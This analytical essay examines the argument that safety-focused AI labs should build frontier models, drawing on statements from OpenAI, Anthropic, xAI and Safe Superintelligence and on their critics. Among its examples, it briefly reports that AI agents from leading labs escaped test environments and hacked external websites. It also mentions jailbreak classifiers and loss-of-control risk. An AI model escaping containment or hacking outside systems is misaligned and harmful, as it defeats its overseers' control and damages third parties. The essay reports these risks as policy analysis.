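# The claim that safety-minded AI labs must lead because AI is dangerous

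## What the claim says and which labs have made it

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They argue that someone will build the technology anyway and that some developers are more careful than others, so the careful ones should lead. This argument, the leadership claim, goes back at least to 2015, when the founders of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, used it in private emails. The founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have each given some version of it since. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defended it at the greatest length.

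In this debate, the frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A warning lab is a company that builds such models and publicly warns that they could cause a catastrophe. These companies usually say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn the tasks humans can, or superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence.

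The claim is convenient for the labs that make it. An outsider might see the danger of AI as a reason to stop the work, while these labs treat it as a reason to do work that also brings them revenue and influence. This convenience does not make the argument false, but it explains why people disagree about whether the claim reflects an honest strategy, a cover for ordinary ambition, or a sincere belief distorted by self-interest.

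### The argument in steps

Written out, the claim has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. If one developer abstains, others will build it anyway.
3. Developers differ in how careful they are, and the difference affects how dangerous the result is.
4. A careful developer at or ahead of the frontier can make the outcome better than it could by staying away.
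5. We are a careful developer.
6. So we should build.

Premise 1, the warning that AI is dangerous, is by itself a reason for nobody to build it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's reasons and strategy, describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The leadership claim therefore depends on the danger being serious enough to require care but tractable enough for care to work. Even in the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic planned to gather evidence that safety techniques fail and to raise the alarm. It expected that only work on large models would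 yield such evidence.

Premise 2 is a forecast about companies and governments, and research on AI models cannot settle it. One company's abstention would leave its rivals free to carry on, but a law or treaty that bound all of them might not, so it is a stronger claim that AI development cannot be stopped at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes that stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also proposes legal speed limits on the most advanced work. His view that a pause is undesirable reflects the great benefits he expects from AI, above all in medicine. Those benefits are a separate reason to build AI, which would hold just as well if it were perfectly safe.

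The warning gives some support to premise 3. Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on developers' choices, such as what safeguards they build against misuse, how carefully they train a model, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, it matters who builds AI, but it does not follow that the actual companies differ widely in how safely they build it, or that outsiders can tell which companies are safer.

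Premise 4 implicitly depends on a careful lab's net effect, since the lab may do good at the frontier but also adds a competitor to the race. The net effect is measured against the counterfactual risk, which is the risk the world would face if that lab did not exist or did not compete. Amodei accepts this test. He wrote that a company run on his plan could leave the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist, mainly through a "race to the top". By this he means that a careful lab's example and market success push rivals to adopt safer practices. He grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

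Premise 5 is a lab's judgment of itself. In notes on Anthropic's *Core Views*, Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive partly because it doesn't discuss incentives, when founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster. The essay does allow that Anthropic may be "biased by our work on AI development", but that sentence is about the company's forecast of rapid progress and doesn't address its carefulness. Matuschak's other complaint, about premise 4, was that Anthropic had not explained why other labs would take any notice of its safety work. The race to the top is an answer to that complaint.

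### Three strengths of the claim

The phrase "at or ahead of the frontier" covers claims of very different strength, and much of the public dispute comes from people attacking one of these claims while their opponents defend another.

Under the presence version of the claim, a careful lab should be at the frontier. Anthropic argued in a 2023 essay that safety research needs frontier models, and worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. A lab in second or third place can still have such models. Anthropic reported that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research before any public release, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

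In the lead version of the claim, a careful lab should be ahead. Amodei's November 2026 essay also makes this version of the claim. He wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it can pull the others up with more force, and added in a footnote that it still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. He therefore prefers the lead version and treats the presence version as a fallback. Two months earlier, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) had pointed out that Amodei's company was already winning the race he proposed to slow.

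In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic moved from one version of the claim towards the other. The company first doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push progress forward, according to the letter. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and so did not see the earliest stage from inside, but the company's own account of holding Claude back in 2022 is consistent with that description.

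In the exclusive version of the claim, only one lab is fit to build AI. None of the founding statements discussed below makes this claim, and the best-known example comes from a critic, Jensen Huang, describing what he took Amodei to believe. OpenAI's 2018 Charter comes close to ruling it out. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and advocacy would not be enough, but it also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that thought only it was fit to build AI would have had no reason to make that promise. The Charter no longer reflects OpenAI's position, and Index.vn (2026) called the company's newer principles a 180-degree shift on competition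 with rival labs.

Between the lead and exclusive versions is a position that accepts that others will build AI but trusts none of them to go first. "Only we should be first" is a weaker claim than "only we should build", though the difference may not reassure rivals. Zarkesh writes that a large part of Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier takes this intermediate form.

### The founders' own words

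Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the leadership claim in almost pure form in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. The email is the first item in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through the two men's later lawsuit and by OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was asserting premise 2 and then the lead version of the claim. A month later he proposed a mission "to create the first general AI", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the project was under way.

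Altman's first email does not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave a reason in February 2016, when he wrote that victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* reports that Musk gave a somewhat different account in 2023. He recalled that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not been taking AI safety seriously, that Google's parent company had three-quarters of the world's AI talent, and that he had decided the world needed "some kind of counterweight". The emails deserve more weight than a recollection eight years later, and they are mainly about the danger of one company holding too much power, with less about accidents and loss of control.

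Anthropic came next, founded in 2021 by Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others from OpenAI, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Fortune reported in *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that Dario Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a podcast interview he gave in July 2025. Without naming Altman, Amodei said that a company's safety efforts cannot succeed unless its leaders are trustworthy and their motives sincere, and that anyone working for an insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad". In its 2023 essay, Anthropic warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that competitive races might lead companies or nations to deploy systems that no one should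 trust.

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, after warning about AI for years. The headline of Pastis's report on the launch (2023) quotes his line that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". In March of that year he had signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Founding a lab after signing that call need not be inconsistent, since a person can want everyone to pause and, when they do not, decide to take part. Musk explained his decision in roughly this way, saying that AGI now looked likely to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator has little influence (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*).

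This time Musk counted OpenAI among the careless parties. He called it closed and "voracious for profit", and offered xAI as an alternative that he hoped would be better than both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He was not a neutral critic, since Hagy reports that he had left OpenAI in 2018 after Altman and the other co-founders refused to let him take control. His version of the claim also assumes a different view of competition from Anthropic's. Musk said that competition "makes companies honest", and Kyle Kosic, a former OpenAI employee on xAI's first team, named monopolization by a few companies as the biggest danger of AI. If they are right, another lab helps simply by existing. Anthropic's 2023 essay treats competitive pressure as one of the sources of danger, so on that view adding a competitor is not enough to justify a new lab.

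Safe Superintelligence followed in June 2024. Its best-known founder is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. The other two are Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple (Hetzner, 2024). In its founding statement, the company promised "one goal and one product" and said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It described its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The statement names no rival, but Computing's *Ilya Sutskever forms new AI startup to pursue 'safe superintelligence'* treats the remark about commercial pressures as telling, given Sutskever's history at OpenAI. The statement is also the barest version of the claim, because the founders call safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the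 time but don't explain why anyone must build superintelligence, or who would if they did not. Nor does it warn of the danger, though a year earlier, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike had written that nobody had a way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI.

Each new lab cast an earlier one as the careless party, openly or by implication, and redefined "careful" as whatever the earlier lab seemed to lack. In 2015 it meant a nonprofit that would spread the power of AI widely. For Amodei it meant leaders with sincere motives. Musk in 2023 wanted an AI that was "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and Sutskever wanted freedom from product cycles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei puts the worst alternative outside the industry, writing that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

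This history makes it hard to accept premise 5 on a founder's word. Several former OpenAI insiders came to think that it was not the careful lab it had set out to be. If they were right, a lab's early good intentions are weak evidence of how it will behave later, and this applies to the newer labs too. If they were wrong, founders tend to exaggerate their rivals' carelessness, and premise 3 has less support.

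### "Only they should do it"

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers rely on. At a press briefing in Paris on 11 June 2025, a reporter asked him about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He said Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025), Huang's own view was that safe development happens in the open and not "in a dark room".

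Anthropic denied it. A spokesperson said that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had argued for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* carried the same statement. When Alex Kantrowitz brought up Amodei's critics in the podcast of 30 July, Amodei mentioned the accusation that he thinks he is the only one who can build AI safely "and therefore wants to control the entire industry". He called this an "outrageous lie" and said it was the most outrageous he had ever heard.

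Huang was referring to the exclusive version. Amodei denied it, but in somewhat stronger terms than Huang had used. Huang had spoken of who *should* build AI, while Amodei answered a charge about who *can* build it and added a wish for control. Amodei was defending the presence version, in which a careful lab works among others and tries to influence them. The record supports his denial of the exclusive version, because a race to the top requires other labs to take part, and a lab that wanted to be the only builder would have no reason to care what its rivals copied. But he did not deny the lead version, which he defended in print the following year, and in the interview in which he made the denial, he also said that he had helped found Anthropic because he doubted the sincerity of leaders elsewhere.

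Nvidia's reply to the podcast shifted the complaint from Amodei's beliefs to the effects of his policies. Lichtenberg quotes a spokesperson accusing him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that would protect established firms from developers who release their models freely. That charge could be true even if Amodei has never held the exclusive version of the claim. Nvidia also has an interest here, since it sells chips and does better when more companies are building AI.

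Disputes like this one have produced four positions on the leadership claim. Its defenders hold that it is true and honestly meant, because safety work needs frontier models and a careful lab with commercial influence can raise standards at other labs. Its harshest critics regard the warnings as moral cover, meaning a moral reason that makes profitable conduct look justified but doesn't guide it. Others, including Zarkesh, think the belief is sincere but heavily influenced by motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence so as to reach a conclusion that benefits oneself, usually without noticing. Still others reject the replacement argument, which holds that one may do a harmful thing because someone else, perhaps someone worse, would otherwise do it. In their view, even an honest lab with reckless rivals has not shown that it may build frontier models.

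## The case that careful labs must work at the frontier

A lab that trained only safe models would do little for the world if less careful labs kept training unsafe ones, so defenders of the leadership claim have to explain how one company's good conduct could make other companies' models safer. Amodei's answer is the race to the top. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that this does not mean a rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. On his account, a careful lab can help without winning such a rush, so long as its example and what he calls "market-like forces" change what its rivals do.

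### Methods that rivals can copy

The simplest way for a lab to influence its rivals is to publish safety methods they can use. When a safety team finds a better way to shape a model's behavior or block its misuse, engineers elsewhere can adopt it with less work than inventing it would have taken. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks of every kind, because it does not want to speed up the field. If a lab publishes its safety methods but withholds its capabilities methods, the rest of the industry should gain more in safety than in speed.

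The two kinds of research overlap, though. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models better behaved and also easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research and treats the overlap as an advantage, since developers will invest more in safety if it makes their products more valuable. That is probably true, but it also means that the safety methods most likely to spread are those that help all developers sell more AI, and that developers will need another reason to adopt safeguards that only add cost.

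A lab does not need to lead to publish safety research, and a university can publish it too. But a university cannot easily show that a safeguard works in a product with millions of users. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version of Anthropic's safety policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes how the company made Claude resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, when users sought help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to develop classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Other teams then had to run them cheaply in the live product, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get partner companies that also serve Claude to run the same checks. A rival that wants to know whether it can afford all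 this can learn more from a competitor's product than from a paper. The careful lab has to be in the market to provide that evidence, but being first adds little.

### Recruits, customers and the press

Amodei's favorite example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many of them joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". He compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens implicitly and in many places at once.

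The mechanism depends on skilled researchers being scarce enough for a company to care why it lost one. They must also want X enough to choose an employer for it, and the rival must find it easier to adopt X than to offer more money or merely advertise X. That last condition is doubtful for practices that outsiders cannot check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether candidates' stated reasons are reliable. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and so has a reason to cite X, which could mislead the rival about how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. Amodei's evidence for the mechanism is his own experience, and he doesn't name a practice or a company that changed.

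He makes a weaker claim about customers and the press, saying only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" exists there. A business that gets a safeguard from one supplier can ask for it from the next, and a journalist can ask other labs why they lack it. Customers will probably press labs for practices that protect them, such as good security. They have less reason to press for practices that protect strangers, and may even resist them. Screening for weapons questions, for example, inconveniences customers with false alarms, while the benefit goes to everybody else. Journalists don't bear that inconvenience, so press attention is the more promising route for such practices.

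These pressures work only if a lab can compete with its rivals for staff and customers, so it must be near the frontier. A company two years behind would attract few candidates, and nobody would ask rivals to imitate it. Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether a lab must also lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety. The list includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied in October 2026 that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled that comment better. A month later, he also conceded that a company need not lead for the race to the top to work.

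Amodei admits that a lead also speeds up the field, and he writes that Anthropic has spent six years trying to navigate this tension and has made many mistakes. He points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz objects that a company racing towards superintelligence to set an example induces its rivals to race as well as to copy the example, which is a poor trade if the example falls well short of what safety requires. Amodei's admission makes it harder to defend the claim that careful labs must lead than the claim that they must be present at the frontier. A defender of the lead has to show that its extra influence on rivals outweighs the extra speed, and Amodei estimates neither.

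### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic's 2023 essay gave four reasons why safety researchers must work with large models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticize and correct its own answers using written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow, because they are worried about future models. The last reason was that researchers would need proof if large models turned out to be very dangerous.

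This justifies building frontier models only if the dangers appear while they are still small enough to study. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, and that signs of trouble might be sudden and hard to spot. A lab that expects larger models to surprise it has as much reason to build them slowly as to study them. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off because it feared both speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology and falling too far behind to do useful research.

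By September 2026, Amodei thought extra time for alignment work had become more valuable. He wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought that if labs had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

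This supports the claim that safety research needs capable models. It gives much less support to building still more capable ones now, because existing models offer enough to keep researchers busy for some time. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion and proposes pacing, meaning slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The research argument therefore supports only working at the frontier, not leading it, and may not even require a safety-minded lab to build frontier models. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that frontier safety research requires an institution that can work with large models and puts safety first. An outside institute with deep access to other companies' models might qualify. The reason for a lab to train and sell its own models is partly control over the research and partly money.

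In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values and behavior, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. On this view, a careful lab needs revenue because it would otherwise soon be unable to afford the models it wants to study.

### Standing with lawmakers

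Some safeguards will never spread through hiring and publicity, because they cost too much or because a company doesn't care about looking good, so only law can make companies adopt them. A frontier lab can help such a law pass by voluntarily doing what it wants the law to require. Karnofsky writes that the officials he has dealt with care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly hurting the industry's progress and speed. They will therefore find it much easier to require what developers already do than what no one has tried. A lab that adopts a safeguard and keeps selling its products answers the objection that the safeguard would ruin the business, and legislators can then impose it on companies that would never have volunteered.

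A lab can also supply evidence of danger. Anthropic built this idea into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's own rules tying the training and release of its models to safety measures. It first issued the policy in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The original version set thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone produce a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explains that when a model reached a threshold, the company planned to adopt the safeguards itself and then take its evidence to other companies and governments so that they would act too.

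Anthropic itself says this part of the plan mostly failed. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to measure the risk, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies were done. This left Anthropic with only weak evidence to offer others about the risk. It does say it achieved a more modest aim, which was to get rivals and legislators to adopt the idea of published safety frameworks.

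Four months later, Amodei (2026) was more hopeful in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Before 2025, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have burdened companies without addressing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He presented the cyberattack skills of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as proof that AI now has national strategic consequences. He now wanted the United States to regulate frontier models as it does airplanes, with compulsory testing and the power to block a release, and said that other companies were coming to accept positions Anthropic had held for years.

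The difference between the biological and the cyber evidence suggests that this mechanism works when officials can check a demonstration of the danger. They can do so when a model finds serious flaws in real software. Nobody can run the equivalent demonstration with a pathogen, and loss of control over an AI system may be even harder to show in advance. The mechanism also requires lawmakers to believe a company that has a stake in the rules it recommends. Any lab with a serious product can show that a safeguard is practical, but a lead has some value for finding early evidence of danger, because the lab with the most capable model will usually see a new danger first. OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave a related reason for staying at the cutting edge.

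### Why not stop alone?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's formal reason for not simply stopping work on AI it considers dangerous and hoping that others follow. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to install safety measures while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

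Karnofsky gives a more detailed version, which he stresses is his own. He thinks AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model for such problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each is tempted to go on. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab might hold back first to show good faith. But he thinks this would achieve nothing with some firms not far behind the frontier, which he declines to name, because they want to overtake their rivals and would see another company's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

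Karnofsky doubts that a lone pause would work as an alarm. His reason is what he calls the grey zone, the potentially vast gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince the world that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that stopped work at such a moment would mostly look like it was crying wolf. He allows that a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to sound the alarm, depending on the evidence and the politics of the time. He objects only to promising one in advance.

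Such a promise can also distort a lab's view of its own models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it would require the company to pause or take very costly measures. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure inside Anthropic, though he doesn't believe it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

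The case against pausing unilaterally holds only if rivals are close behind and less careful. Anthropic accepts this in an appendix to the policy, which covers models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

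This may be the best argument for the lead version of the claim. A company that is well ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety without being overtaken, while a company in second place has no lead to use. But the promise takes effect only on clear evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell, so in a close race the promise might never apply.

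This argument is compatible with everyone slowing down together. Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown seemed a realistic alternative, and Amodei's September plan asks companies and governments to arrange one. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman was supporting a collective slowdown and did not claim that OpenAI should lead.

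Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This can be reconciled with the argument that pausing alone would leave the field to the least careful labs, if care would make no difference in that situation. When every lab's model would be equally uncontrollable, a careful lab has nothing to gain from building another one and can do more good by explaining why it stopped.

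### The "calculated bet"

Askell and colleagues give the shortest statement of the whole case in the constitution. They grant that Anthropic is in a "peculiar position", developing a technology that it believes may be among the most dangerous in history. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The plural "labs" makes this the presence version of the claim. They do not publish any odds that the bet will succeed or any estimate of how much worse the world would be without Anthropic.

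Later in the document, in a passage on what it owes Claude, Anthropic concedes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems have moral status. Anthropic says it works instead in a "non-ideal environment" of competition, limited time and resources, and immature science, but it accepts full responsibility for its actions. It apologizes to Claude for any unnecessary costs Claude may be bearing, if Claude is the kind of being whose interests matter morally. It also acknowledges that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with its strategy.

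The leadership claim depends on an admission like this, though critics may read it as a confession. The claim justifies building only as a response to bad conditions, so anyone who makes it honestly has to say that the conditions are bad. A lab that relies on those conditions should therefore also try to change them where it can. The lab itself helps create competition and commercial pressure, so it cannot treat them simply as outside conditions.

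### Warning as a duty

On this view, if one lab cannot make AI safe alone and would achieve little by stopping alone, it should warn others about the danger. It needs governments and other companies to act, and they will not act on a danger they don't understand. The lab also knows things about its models that outsiders cannot easily learn. Amodei lists sharing detailed risk analyses with the public as one way a careful lab improves oversight. In September he wrote that Anthropic had kept informing the public even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

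Careful labs have a duty to warn soberly about AI's dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the least sensible people discussing AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. If warnings are meant to bring about good laws, exaggerating them defeats that purpose, because legislators who feel misled will be harder to persuade the next time.

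Anthropic has written part of this duty into the RSP. The company commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that other companies' systems already create. If it goes ahead in a high-risk situation partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if that reasoning plays a major role in the decision. A company that wanted only to sell would have little reason to disclose the absolute risk when a comparison with rivals would make it look better.

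An earlier form of the duty was stricter. In 2023 METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with Karnofsky on the idea of such policies. METR proposed that a company that kept scaling up its models because of reckless rivals should tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe and that the danger of catastrophe was immediate. Karnofsky now says he would tone down that language because evidence about AI risk is much less clear-cut than he and METR expected.

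## The case that the warnings serve the lab's own interests

A lab can benefit from the warnings it says it has a duty to give, and its harshest critics think it gives them for that reason. About two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, ABC News published *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), in which Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules in an unregulated market. Burke also pointed to the coming midterm elections and to the money that the labs and their investors stood to make from stock market listings.

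Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of extinction also distracts from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is the better answer, because OpenAI probably gave something up by pausing, whereas a company might call for regulation because the regulation would suit it. Burke's evidence is mostly about incentives, though. It shows that both companies have reasons to warn that have nothing to do with danger, but not whether they acted on those reasons.

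A warning of catastrophe can help a lab in at least four ways. It can advertise how powerful the product is, make rivals look unfit, win support for rules that only big companies can bear, and give staff, customers and investors a moral reason to back the company. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Advertising a powerful product

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the charge that the warnings are advertising, but he states it well. The argument is that if AI is smart enough to kill all humans, "it must be smart enough for ...". On this view, the warnings help the lab win customers and help it even more with investors, whose returns depend on how capable future models become.

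The best evidence comes from comparing Anthropic's public warnings with its pitches to investors, as Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) does. In 2023 Anthropic warned that using advanced AI in AI research could bring catastrophic risks sooner, while a leaked investor presentation from the same year offered a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says the company meanwhile boasts to prospective investors that recursive self-improvement is a "competitive advantage".

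So Anthropic has presented the same capability as a hazard to the public and as an asset to investors. That is awkward for the company, but it doesn't quite show that the warnings are advertising. The company promoted the capability to investors without mentioning catastrophe, and a lab can show off its models by publishing test scores. A warning that some future system may escape human control also gives customers very little evidence of whether the current one can do their accounts.

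Jensen Huang made a narrower charge at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because "the industry is getting ready to launch some products", and asked what better way there was to create demand "than to create a problem". This is more plausible than the general version, since a company that shows its model can break into software can then sell a tool for defending software. But the problem was real. Later that month, Burke's report noted that AI agents from leading labs had gotten out of their test environments and hacked into external websites.

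Huang sells chips, so he has his own interest in calming these fears. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Amodei could likewise be promoting his own interests and sincerely fear AI.

Alexander argues against the claim that the warnings are advertising by saying that the leaders now giving them gave the same ones before they had AI companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is good evidence that the warnings did not begin as advertising, though Altman's 2015 emails show that he, at least, connected his worry to a plan for a laboratory very early. It is weaker evidence about how companies use the warnings now, because a marketing department can use a belief that the founder has held for years.

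The warnings can also hurt the lab. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. But a prospectus is poor evidence of motive, because companies have to disclose their risks to investors. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, counted an unusually long 93 pages of risk factors, some of them about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the length may reflect legal caution more than honesty or salesmanship.

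Researchers could test the charge that warnings work as advertising by showing some people a lab's warning and others a neutral statement, then comparing how much each group trusts the lab and would pay for its product. The critics quoted here argue from incentives and timing instead, so the size of the effect, and even its direction, is unknown. A bank's purchasing department might be impressed or alarmed by a supplier that talks about human extinction.

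### Making rivals look unfit

If every lab is building something dangerous, a buyer has reason to prefer the most careful one. A lab that presents itself as careful can therefore use warnings about AI in general to compare itself favorably with competitors, and Anthropic has done so.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A spokesperson added that Anthropic had been the first lab to publish a framework for mitigating catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. This response compared Anthropic with other labs, so it could be true even if Coxon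 was right that the danger was unacceptable.

Amodei did something similar on television, according to Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) recounts that Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost at once. Soares considers this response slippery, and Amodei does seem to have been protecting his company's place in the ranking. But the response also counts against the charge that the warnings are advertising, because someone who used extinction as a sales pitch would hardly have passed up that question.

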